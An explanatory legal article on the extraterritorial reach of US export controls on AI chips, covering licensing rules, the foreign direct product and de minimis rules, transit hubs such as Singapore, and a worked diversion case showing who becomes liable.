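# The extraterritorial reach of US export controls, and why other countries often do not treat chip diversion as a crime

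## AI chip export controls and what diversion means

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain places or people. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls. When it revised the chip rules a year later, BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips as part of an effort to surpass the military capabilities of the United States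 and its allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

AI chips often pass through several companies and countries before they reach a user, which complicates export controls. A factory in Taiwan may make the chip, another firm may build it into a server, a distributor in Singapore may take the order, and a data centre in Malaysia may install the server. The US government holds that its rules apply at each step. Most other governments do not enforce those rules, so a shipment that is a felony under US law may break no law in the country it leaves from.

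### Licences and the law behind them

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods, in a particular quantity, to a particular buyer. Most trade does not need one, including most trade in the ordinary consumer products covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Any item the rules cover is "subject to the EAR", and the BIS *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) sets out the facts that determine whether it also needs a licence.

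To work out whether a sale needs a licence, the trader first finds the item's Export Control Classification Number, which is its entry on a published control list. Anything that the list does not describe falls into a residual class, EAR99. The trader then checks the country of ultimate destination, and finally the end user and the end use, which can trigger a licence requirement even where the classification and the country do not. A sale to a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom covered items may not go without a licence, usually needs one even for EAR99 goods. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached.

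Both American and foreign companies can apply for licences. An applicant who wants to ship AI chips must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total computing power of the goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order. Congress prohibited application fees and stated in the U.S. Code that it wants officials to generally decide within 30 days. The outcome then depends largely on the review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case" review they start with no presumption either way.

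The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws these powers from the Export Control Reform Act, signed on 13 August 2018. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) summarises the two most important provisions. Section 1753 authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. Section 1754 adds the power to keep a list of controlled items, require licences and prohibit unlicensed movements. Both sections cover movements between and within foreign countries, so the agency's claim to control goods abroad rests on the statute's text and not only on its own reading of its mandate. It is less clear how far "US jurisdiction" extends.

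Unlike earlier export control statutes, the Act has no expiry date. It also lets BIS change the rules without consulting the public first, so foreign governments and traders can have very little warning. BIS can punish violations by imposing civil penalties or barring a company from receiving US exports, while the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations.

### How the rules classify a chip

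The two main entries on the control list for AI chips are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. Companion entries, marked with the suffix ".z", cover products that belong elsewhere on the list but contain such a chip. A chip therefore remains controlled when it is built into a server, which matters because data centres buy servers. The chips and the products that contain them are together called advanced computing items.

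The principal yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the 2025 text of 3A090 defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Industry convention counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheets follow the same convention, so multiplying a datasheet's speed by the bit length gives the same result as the formula. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

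The H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the largest AI systems of recent years, has a TPP of 15,832. NVIDIA lists its speed for 8-bit arithmetic as 3,958 teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips multiplications by zero, but the US formula counts only the speed without sparsity. An earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), which rounds the listed speed to 4,000 teraFLOPS, says performance without sparsity is half the listed value. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

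A chip falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is about 3.3 times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also qualifies if its performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in larger numbers. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 at almost ten times the limit, which is true only of the 1,600 threshold. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as those for gaming, stay outside both classes unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

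Export-control thresholds encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them. After the first rule barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 from China, the company produced the A800 and H800 to comply with it (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). BIS rewrote the thresholds in 2023.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

If a company ships a server from California to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor then ships it to a company in Malaysia, that is a reexport, because the server moves from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian company sells it to another company in the same city, that is an in-country transfer. US law can require a licence for any of the three, even if neither party to the reexport or the in-country transfer is American.

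The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, so an owner who puts a server to a new use can make a transfer without selling or moving it. Under a provision that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued at the same time, sending goods through one country on the way to another counts as a reexport to the final country. Sending a server from Singapore to Shenzhen by way of Kuala Lumpur is, for US purposes, a reexport to China.

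According to the 2015 guidance, an American-made item also remains subject to the EAR however many times its owners sell it or ship it on. Many servers are not American-made, but the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some foreign goods produced with US technology, software or equipment.

### Controls that states agree and controls that one state imposes

Some items are on the American list because a group of governments agreed to control them. The best-known such group for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists and implement them through national law. In December 2005, for instance, they agreed on a new formula for measuring computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) wrote it into US law the following April. The other members had made the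 same commitment, so a trader who evaded such a control could expect to face a similar rule, with its own penalties, in each of those countries.

The controls on AI chips are largely unilateral. TPP is a US measure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the thresholds and changes them on its own timetable. In 2023, BIS wrote that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, in response to a complaint that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Unilateral controls also make enforcement abroad harder. Some other governments have written their own chip rules, but no common list obliges them to, and where they have not, customs officers have no local offence to look for.

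### What diversion is, and what it is not

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, a use or a country that US rules do not permit. The presence of an American chip in China does not prove diversion, because the chip may have been exported under licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A server can also be diverted without leaving Malaysia, if its owner hands it to a user who needed a licence and had none.

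Press reports and policy papers often call all of this smuggling. The Institute for Progress, for example, describes US criminal prosecutions as involving attempts to smuggle H100 and H200 chips into China. But diversion, customs fraud and smuggling are different acts, and the differences determine which country's courts can act. If a trader in Singapore buys fifty servers and sends them to a buyer in China without the US licence that the sale requires, that is diversion, whatever the paperwork looks like. If the trader truthfully declares to Singapore's customs service that the cargo is fifty servers bound for China, there is no customs fraud. Customs fraud means making a false declaration, for example by describing the servers as office printers or giving a false destination, and it is an offence against the country that receives the declaration. Smuggling in the narrow sense means secretly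 taking goods across a border without going through customs. A single shipment can involve all three, or diversion alone.

If the trader instead keeps the servers in Singapore and rents their computing power to a Chinese company over the internet, the company gets much of what diverted chips would give it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes earlier BIS advice that such a service was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for part of this trade, a step WilmerHale regards as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority.

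### Why transit countries matter

Here, a transit country is a country through which someone sells or ships the chips, other than the United States or the final destination. Singapore is a striking example. According to 2025 statistics, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. The Straits Times reported these figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, alongside an interview with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He discussed the trade on 17 November 2026, a day after Washington announced new restrictions.

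Much of that gap arises because companies use Singapore as a billing hub, handling invoices there for goods that go elsewhere. A multinational with a purchasing office in Singapore can order servers there and have the factory send them directly to a data centre on another continent. The sale then counts as Singaporean although the goods never enter the country. Wong said this is true of the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore.

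The newspaper describes such goods as transshipped, but transshipment strictly means unloading cargo from one ship or aircraft and loading it onto another on the way to its destination. It often takes place in a free trade zone, an area inside a country's territory where traders can land, store, repack and forward goods without paying import duty and with lighter customs formalities. Local officers could at least open the box if a server passed through such a zone, but when only the invoice passes through Singapore, they have no cargo to inspect, and any case must rest on documents and on what the seller knew.

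The figures show how seldom the country of sale is the country of use, but they do not measure diversion. One is a share of money and the other a share of chips, and a company may have lawful reasons to order in one country and install in another. When the seller, the cargo and the final user are in different countries, each government sees only part of the transaction. Wong said that Singapore tracks the chips inside its own data centres and "know[s] exactly" how companies deploy them there, but those chips are only the 1%. Wong added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against businesses that use the city-state to get round them or that break its own laws.

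### The main US rules by date

The rules behind these disputes have changed repeatedly. Several entries below refer to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, and US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS creates the control entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and requires licences to send them to China.
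- October 2023: BIS rewrites the thresholds and extends the licence requirement beyond China to Country Group D:5 and two other groups, D:1 and D:4, with exemptions for close partners.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will replace it.
- November 2026: a rule in force from 19 November adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, restricts the renting of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 and Macau, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

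## How US rules attach to goods, firms and people abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply abroad mostly through goods. If a server is subject to the EAR, anyone who handles it has duties under US law, whatever their nationality and wherever they are. A smaller set of rules applies directly to people and companies, and some of these bind Americans even when they deal in goods the EAR do not cover.

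Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version in force in April 2026, goods become subject to the EAR in four main ways: they originate in the United States, they are located there, they contain a large enough share of controlled American content, or they are made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Any one of these is enough. An American-made office chair in Kuala Lumpur is subject to the EAR, though its owner can resell it to almost anyone without a licence.

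### US origin and passage through the United States

Section 734.3(a)(2) covers all items of US origin "wherever located". Coverage stops only when someone builds the item into a foreign-made product, and the de minimis rule then determines whether the EAR cover the new product. Part 734 does not define US origin, and traders generally go by the place of manufacture. On that basis most Nvidia chips are not of US origin, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, although Nvidia designs them in California. This may change, as Nvidia and TSMC announced in October 2025 that they had made the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona.

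Section 734.3(a)(1) covers everything physically in the United States, including goods in a foreign trade zone and goods in transit between foreign countries. If a Taiwanese server changes planes in Alaska on its way to Brazil, it is subject to the EAR while it is there, and sending it onward is an export to Brazil. Once a foreign-made server has left the United States, this provision no longer applies to it, but another may, and the conditions of any US licence still apply.

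### The de minimis rule

Under section 734.4, a foreign-made product going to most countries, including China, Singapore and Malaysia, is subject to the EAR when controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for the most heavily embargoed countries, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba. US parts count as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for the same destination. The trader calculates the percentage and, for goods, does not have to report it to BIS beforehand.

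Suppose a firm in Penang builds a medical scanner around one US-made AI chip. The chip costs $18,000 and would need a licence for export to China or Iran. The scanner sells for $100,000.

18,000 ÷ 100,000 = 18%

The firm can sell the scanner to China without this rule making it subject to the EAR, because 18% is below the 25% threshold. If the firm sells it to Iran, the 10% threshold applies, so the scanner is subject to the EAR.

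Now suppose that the firm builds a server with eight of the same chips and sells it for $200,000.

(8 × 18,000) ÷ 200,000 = 72%

This server is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The firm would have to sell it for $576,000 to bring the US share down to 25%. The de minimis rule is therefore of little help to anyone who builds AI servers from US-made chips. But if the eight chips come from a factory in Taiwan, the US share drops to zero, because the rule counts only content of US origin. Without a further rule, most servers with Nvidia chips would fall outside the EAR.

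Some foreign-made products fall under US rules however little US content they contain. Most of these have little to do with AI, such as military goods and satellite parts. The case closest to AI is a fast foreign-made computer that contains US-made chips from entry 3A001, an older entry for high-performance electronics, and is going to one of a group of countries that includes China. The rule lists 3A001 but not 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, so a server whose only controlled US parts are 3A090 chips seems to fall under the ordinary 25% threshold.

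The November 2026 rule removed the de minimis threshold in one more situation. Its new section 744.24 requires licences for AI chips that will go into data centres providing a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster calls the section a "see-through" provision, meaning that it applies to US-origin AI chips even after a foreign firm has built them into something else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a reexporter who has reason to know of such a use, at any point in the chain, may not rely on the de minimis rule.

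### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip that contains nothing American, because it depends on how the chip was made. Section 734.9 contains several versions of the rule, each with its own scope. *Out of Control* (2026), Charlynn Teter's comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, divides the test into the output, the inputs, and the destination or end user. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under a given version only if it meets all three parts of that version.

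The output is the product itself. Some versions cover only products under particular control list entries, while others cover any product.

A product can meet the input test in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. Or it may come from a factory where either the factory itself or a "major component" of it is the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Suppose a company in California uses controlled American technology to build an etching machine, and a chip factory in Taiwan needs that machine to make its wafers. Every wafer that goes through the machine meets the input test, even if no American touches the wafer and the chip contains no American parts.

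Teter compares this to contamination and argues that the input test does little to limit the rule. That is hard to dispute for advanced chips, because every factory that makes them depends on some American tools or software. Most of the rule's limits come from the other two parts of the test.

The destination or end-user test depends on where the item is going or who is involved in the deal. It usually also depends on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. A seller who avoids asking obvious questions may therefore still have "knowledge".

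A trader in Malaysia may not know which machines a factory in Taiwan used. BIS publishes a model certificate that a supplier can sign to confirm that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of these versions, but suppliers do not have to provide it, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a company should make. BIS can also notify a company directly that certain foreign-made items are covered, either in writing or orally with written notice within two working days.

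### The advanced computing version and the Entity List versions

The version that matters most for AI chips is the advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h), which covers a short list of products going anywhere in the world. Two of the Entity List versions cover any product, but only where particular companies are involved. BIS marks these companies with a numbered footnote on the Entity List, and the versions are named after those footnotes.

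| Version | Which products | Which destinations or users |
|---|---|---|
| National security, 734.9(b) | Items on the control list for national security reasons | Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2, which include China |
| Entity List footnote 1, 734.9(e)(1) | Any item | Deals involving a footnote 1 company, chiefly Huawei and its affiliates |
| Entity List footnote 4, 734.9(e)(2) | Any item | Deals involving a footnote 4 company, mostly Chinese supercomputing and AI organisations |
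| Entity List footnote 5, 734.9(e)(3) | Certain chipmaking equipment | Footnote 5 companies, and advanced chip plants in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| Advanced computing, 734.9(h) | AI chips, computers containing them, and related technology | Anywhere |

All of these versions also require the product to meet an input test. In the advanced computing version, the qualifying technology and software cover much of electronics, computing and telecommunications.

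Teter is right that the Entity List versions, her main complaint, reach products that nobody regards as dangerous. But she overstates their reach when she says that they stop anyone in the world from selling nearly anything to a marked company, and that a European carmaker could not ship it a sedan. Footnote 5, which she groups with the others, covers only specified chipmaking equipment. Footnotes 1 and 4 cover a sedan only if it meets the input test itself, which depends on the equipment in the car factory. The sedan's chips are a separate problem. In its *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of questions and answers, BIS advises that a wafer maker needs a licence if it knows that a footnote 1 company is a party to a deal for a finished chip, or for a larger assembly containing it. So the carmaker may be free to sell the sedan while its chip supplier, if it knows about the sale, is not free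 to supply the chips.

Under the versions for chipmaking equipment, a foreign machine can qualify merely because it contains a chip from a factory with American tools. The advanced computing version, section 734.9(h), has no equivalent wording. It lists servers among its products, but a server must itself meet the input test, which depends on the software and equipment its maker used and not only on the chip inside. A server maker is likely to use some essential American software or test equipment, and companies in the trade generally treat Nvidia servers as subject to the EAR. But a defendant could dispute this, and prosecutors might have to prove which software and equipment an assembly line in Taiwan used.

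### From 1959 to worldwide scope

The United States adopted the rule in 1959 as a Cold War measure against military goods made abroad with American technology. Teter writes that it controlled military items and satellites for the next sixty years without significant controversy. It applied to products the government had already identified as sensitive, and only to particular destinations.

That changed in 2020 with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but foreign factories could still supply it with chips that were not otherwise subject to the EAR. BIS's first version of the new rule was narrow. According to the checklist BIS published that year, under the heading *General Prohibition No. 3*, the rule depended on whether a listed Huawei company was producing or developing the item, so it mainly covered Huawei's own chip designs. Huawei could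 have got round this by buying chips designed by others. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to any item that met the input test, if the seller knew that a footnote 1 company was a party to the deal.

In February 2022 BIS moved the existing versions of the foreign direct product rule into section 734.9 from a list of general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List. According to the Federal Register notice (2022), the move clarifies their function, which is to determine whether an item falls within the scope of the EAR. Three weeks later, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, BIS reused the method and announced two more versions for Russia and Belarus, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

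The advanced computing version followed in October 2022 and at first applied to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* widened it to the same country groups as the licence requirement. BIS also made it apply worldwide when the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule still read this way in November 2024, according to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

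The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 removed the geographical limit. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the resulting rule as applying to all foreign-made items within its product scope, regardless of destination. The package also included a version for the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. This version treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a factory and the model as its product.

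When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies were unsure which parts still applied because the worldwide wording stayed in the regulations. The November 2026 rule settled this. It repealed the worldwide wording for model weights but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h). Morrison Foerster calls keeping that scope a major development.

The change also affects sales that have nothing to do with China. Suppose a Singaporean university bought a Taiwanese-made server with Nvidia chips from Taiwan in November 2024 and sold it to a Malaysian hospital a year later. Under the 2024 text, section 734.9(h) did not apply to the university's purchase, and the server was outside the EAR unless another route covered it. If the university had instead sold it to a buyer in Shenzhen, that sale would have made the server subject to the EAR. Under the present text, the server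 is subject to the EAR as soon as it is made. BIS can therefore impose a new licence requirement for any country or use without first extending its jurisdiction, as it did for Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026.

### The Seagate penalty

The largest publicly detailed penalty under the foreign direct product rule so far was for sales of hard disk drives to Huawei. On 19 April 2023 BIS announced that Seagate, an American drive maker, and its Singapore subsidiary would pay $300 million for selling the drives without a licence. BIS described it as the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in its history. It alleged 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, covering more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion.

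Seagate's disk drives were subject to the EAR because Seagate made them with equipment, including testing equipment, that met the input test, and because the buyer was Huawei. Nobody alleged that the drives were sensitive products. When the rule changed in August 2020, Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued and became Huawei's only supplier. According to BIS, Seagate had read the rule as applying only to the last stage of its manufacturing process, when it should have examined the entire process.

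That reading matters for anyone making goods abroad, because almost any long production line includes an essential American machine. But Seagate settled, so no court ruled on whether its reading of the text or BIS's was correct. Seagate was also unusually easy to pursue, because its operational headquarters were in California and it needed access to American technology and customers. A Malaysian trading company without those ties would have had much less reason to pay.

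### US persons abroad

Under section 744.6, some duties attach to "US persons" rather than to goods. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it, but an American who works there is.

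US persons need a licence to support certain activities, even if every item involved is outside the EAR. These activities concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in certain countries. Support includes shipping goods, arranging for others to ship them, and providing services. In October 2022 BIS added advanced chip manufacturing in China. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, the new controls forbade US persons anywhere in the world to support Chinese plants that make certain chips. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American staff that month to stop serving customers in China. Their Dutch colleagues could continue with work that no other rule prevented.

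Section 744.6 matters less in the trade in finished AI chips. If an American sales manager in Singapore sells diverted servers, the rules on goods already apply, as they would to a Singaporean colleague. The section adds restrictions when the goods are outside the EAR or when the user is in a listed category, such as a Chinese military intelligence body.

BIS can also respond to a company's past conduct with a denial order, which bars a named person or company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. Section 734.5 covers activities that such an order prohibits, whether US or foreign persons carry them out.

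### General Prohibition Ten, and causing or aiding a violation

Most export rules apply when an item moves or changes hands, but General Prohibition Ten, section 736.2(b)(10), covers dealings around that time and afterwards. It forbids anyone to deal with an item subject to the EAR, including by selling, buying, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing it, while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No licence exception is available.

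Suppose a data centre in Johor buys fifty servers in good faith, then learns that the seller obtained them by lying to the manufacturer about the end user. A breach of General Prohibition Ten requires knowledge, so the data centre has not broken it up to that point. Once it knows, it may not run, sell or even store the servers without permission from BIS, which it can request through a procedure in the EAR. An operator who ignores strong warning signs may also be in breach.

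Section 764.2(b) prohibits causing, aiding, abetting, inducing or permitting a violation by someone else. Other paragraphs prohibit attempted violations, conspiracy, false statements to BIS and acts intended to evade the rules. A broker who introduces a buyer to a seller and never touches the goods can therefore be liable, as can a director who signs a false end-user statement.

These provisions apply to foreigners as well as Americans. The Export Control Reform Act makes wilful violations a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the law, although some provisions, such as General Prohibition Ten, still require knowledge. Under section 734.12, a person who complies with foreign export rules still has to comply with the EAR, and the reverse is also true. A permit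 from the Malaysian government is therefore no defence to a US charge.

### Buyers headquartered in China

Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence for AI chips intended for any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. A rule based only on destination would be easy to avoid by ordering through a subsidiary in another country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) gives the purpose as stopping such firms from securing chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. If the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company orders servers for a building in Kuala Lumpur, the seller needs a US licence even though the goods never enter China.

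The test depends on where companies are based, not on their owners' nationality. A Singapore firm owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore has no parent company in China, so it falls outside the rule as worded. The Entity List has its own ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended in November 2025 for one year.

BIS and the trade disagree about how far the words "for an entity" extend in section 744.23(a)(3). Holland & Knight reports that BIS, in the preamble to its November 2026 rule, maintains that the words have always covered a Chinese company that buys chips directly or indirectly for someone else to hold, or that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad. BIS advises companies that read the section more narrowly and broke it to come forward. Morrison Foerster regards BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements as contestable.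 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and that companies had gone ahead on the basis that renting was lawful. The objection is strong for rentals, because BIS itself had earlier advised that such a service was outside the EAR. It is much weaker for purchases, since a company that pays for a server is an ordinary example of someone the server is for.

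### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS's widest use of General Prohibition Ten concerned chips that China designs rather than chips it buys. On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D.

Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made in a factory with American equipment, so they meet the input test. They also meet the rest of the test under at least one version, because they are powerful enough for entry 3A090 and Huawei is a footnote 1 company. Even the design files may be covered, since section 734.9(h) extends to technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for making a chip. A factory that made Ascend chips for Huawei would therefore have needed a licence to deliver them, and BIS thought it likely that nobody had obtained one. If so, a violation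 occurred when the chips were made and delivered, and anyone who knows this and then buys or uses them breaks General Prohibition Ten.

BIS's press release initially went further, announcing guidance that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". Within days BIS had softened this to say that the guidance alerted industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. China's commerce ministry had objected strongly, and it warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law.

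The second wording is closer to the regulation. A user of an Ascend chip breaks General Prohibition Ten only if the chip is subject to the EAR, a violation has occurred, and the user knows about it. The first wording presented all three conditions as already met. But the change had limited effect, because BIS altered its press release and left the guidance in place. A company in Malaysia that has read the guidance would find it difficult to argue that it did not know there might be a problem. By publishing its suspicions, BIS made it easier to prove knowledge against everyone who buys the chips later.

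### One shipment, step by step

In the following invented case, set in December 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips ends up in Shenzhen without a US licence for China.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 chips in Taiwan. They are not of US origin and have never been in the United States, so the first two routes do not apply. The advanced computing rule applies because the H100 falls under entry 3A090, TSMC's factory depends on American equipment, and the rule covers every destination. TSMC's delivery to a server maker elsewhere in Taiwan is an in-country transfer. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip falls in the strictest class, but BIS has approved Nvidia as a designer, and the delivery is legal without a licence.

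A Taiwanese company builds the chips into a server and tests it with American equipment that it could not do without. The server is on the advanced computing rule's product list and meets the input test, which is enough to make it subject to the EAR. The de minimis rule would not cover it, because its US-made network cards are worth $12,000, or 4% of its $300,000 price. Nobody is liable merely because the server is subject to the EAR.

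A Singapore firm orders the server and tells the manufacturer that a data centre in Johor will use it, but the firm has already promised it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Since 19 November 2026, shipments of such servers to Malaysia have generally needed a licence, and the manufacturer obtains one based on the firm's claim. It then ships the server directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, and only the invoice passes through Singapore.

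The server was bound for China from the start, so under section 734.14(c) the stop in Malaysia is only transit, and a licence for Johor does not cover the journey to China. The Singapore firm is liable for causing the violation and for the false statement that reached BIS through the manufacturer, although the server never entered Singapore. The manufacturer did not know the server was going to China, so a criminal case against it would fail for lack of intent. BIS could in principle still seek a civil penalty, but a manufacturer that made proper checks and found no warning signs would have a good argument against one.

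A small trading company in Kuala Lumpur receives the imported server and stores it in a warehouse. Its director, a Malaysian citizen who has never been to the United States, knows about the buyer in Shenzhen. Receiving and storing the server with that knowledge breaks General Prohibition Ten, so the director and the company are liable before the server moves again. The warehouse owner, who believes the boxes are waiting for a truck to Johor, is not liable.

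If the director instead sold the server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, the server would stay in Malaysia. The sale would still need a licence under the headquarters rule, because it would be an in-country transfer to a company whose ultimate parent is in China.

**The journey to China.** The director instead relabels the boxes and books a flight to Shenzhen via Bangkok. This is a reexport to China without the required licence, so the trading company has broken the basic licensing rule. The director is personally liable for aiding the violation and for conspiring with the Singapore firm, and because the director acted wilfully, US prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The statute provides no defence for being a foreigner or for having done everything from an office in Kuala Lumpur, though these facts may well keep the director out of an American courtroom. A freight agent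 who knew what was in the boxes and where they came from would be liable for transporting them. An American employee of the Singapore firm who helped would be liable on the same basis as the others.

The server stays subject to the EAR after it arrives in Shenzhen. The buyer breaks General Prohibition Ten by using it while knowing that it was shipped there in violation of the EAR, and so does a technician who knows this and later flies in from Singapore to repair it.

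## Which shipments and computing services needed a licence, before and after November 2026

On 18 November 2026 a server maker in Taiwan could send Nvidia H100 servers to an ordinary data centre in Malaysia without a US licence, but from 19 November it needed one. The older rules still apply to shipments made under them, so whether a particular chip was shipped lawfully depends first on the date.

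### The licence-free first leg

From 17 November 2023, whether a shipment needed a licence usually depended on its destination and the buyer's headquarters. Mondaq's 2023 list of countries that needed a licence includes Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, but not Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to other countries usually still needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A shipment to a small Singapore trading company with no Chinese parent therefore usually didn't need one, even if nobody knew much about the company.

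The sale was still illegal if the buyer planned to send the servers on to China, because US rules treat the whole journey as one reexport. But nothing about the shipment showed whether it was ordinary trade or part of a felony, because the servers, flight and invoice could be the same in both cases.

Diversion was harder to detect when the seller needed no licence, because BIS had no application to examine before the goods moved. A sale from Taiwan to Singapore might involve no filing with any US agency. Investigators had to work backwards from chips that turned up in China, or from a customer whose orders did not match its buildings.

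It also made diversion harder to prove. The servers' arrival in Singapore was not evidence of diversion, so prosecutors had to show that someone later sent them to China or already meant to at the time of the sale. Evidence of the onward shipment is mostly in the transit country's warehouses and freight records, or in China, where US agents cannot collect it. Evidence of the plan consists of private messages and the buyer's signed statement about who would use the servers. That statement is often the easiest thing to prove false, but the buyer usually gave it to a manufacturer or distributor, not to a US official. Singapore's prosecutors later built a case on such statements.

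A patient buyer could do even better by installing the servers in Malaysia, letting the supplier inspect them, and reselling them months later. Then even the first statement might have been true when the buyer signed it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the year after it

The United States nearly closed this gap in 2025. On 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries and buyers. Eighteen close partners could receive chips with few restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes could expect refusals. Most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, each had an allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Data centre operators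 that accepted security conditions could apply for more.

Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. A trader with several unconnected shell companies could have bought many chips within that limit, so the rule would not have ended diversion through Southeast Asia. But a buyer of tens of thousands of chips would have had to apply to BIS or accept its conditions.

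Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which took eighteen months to replace.

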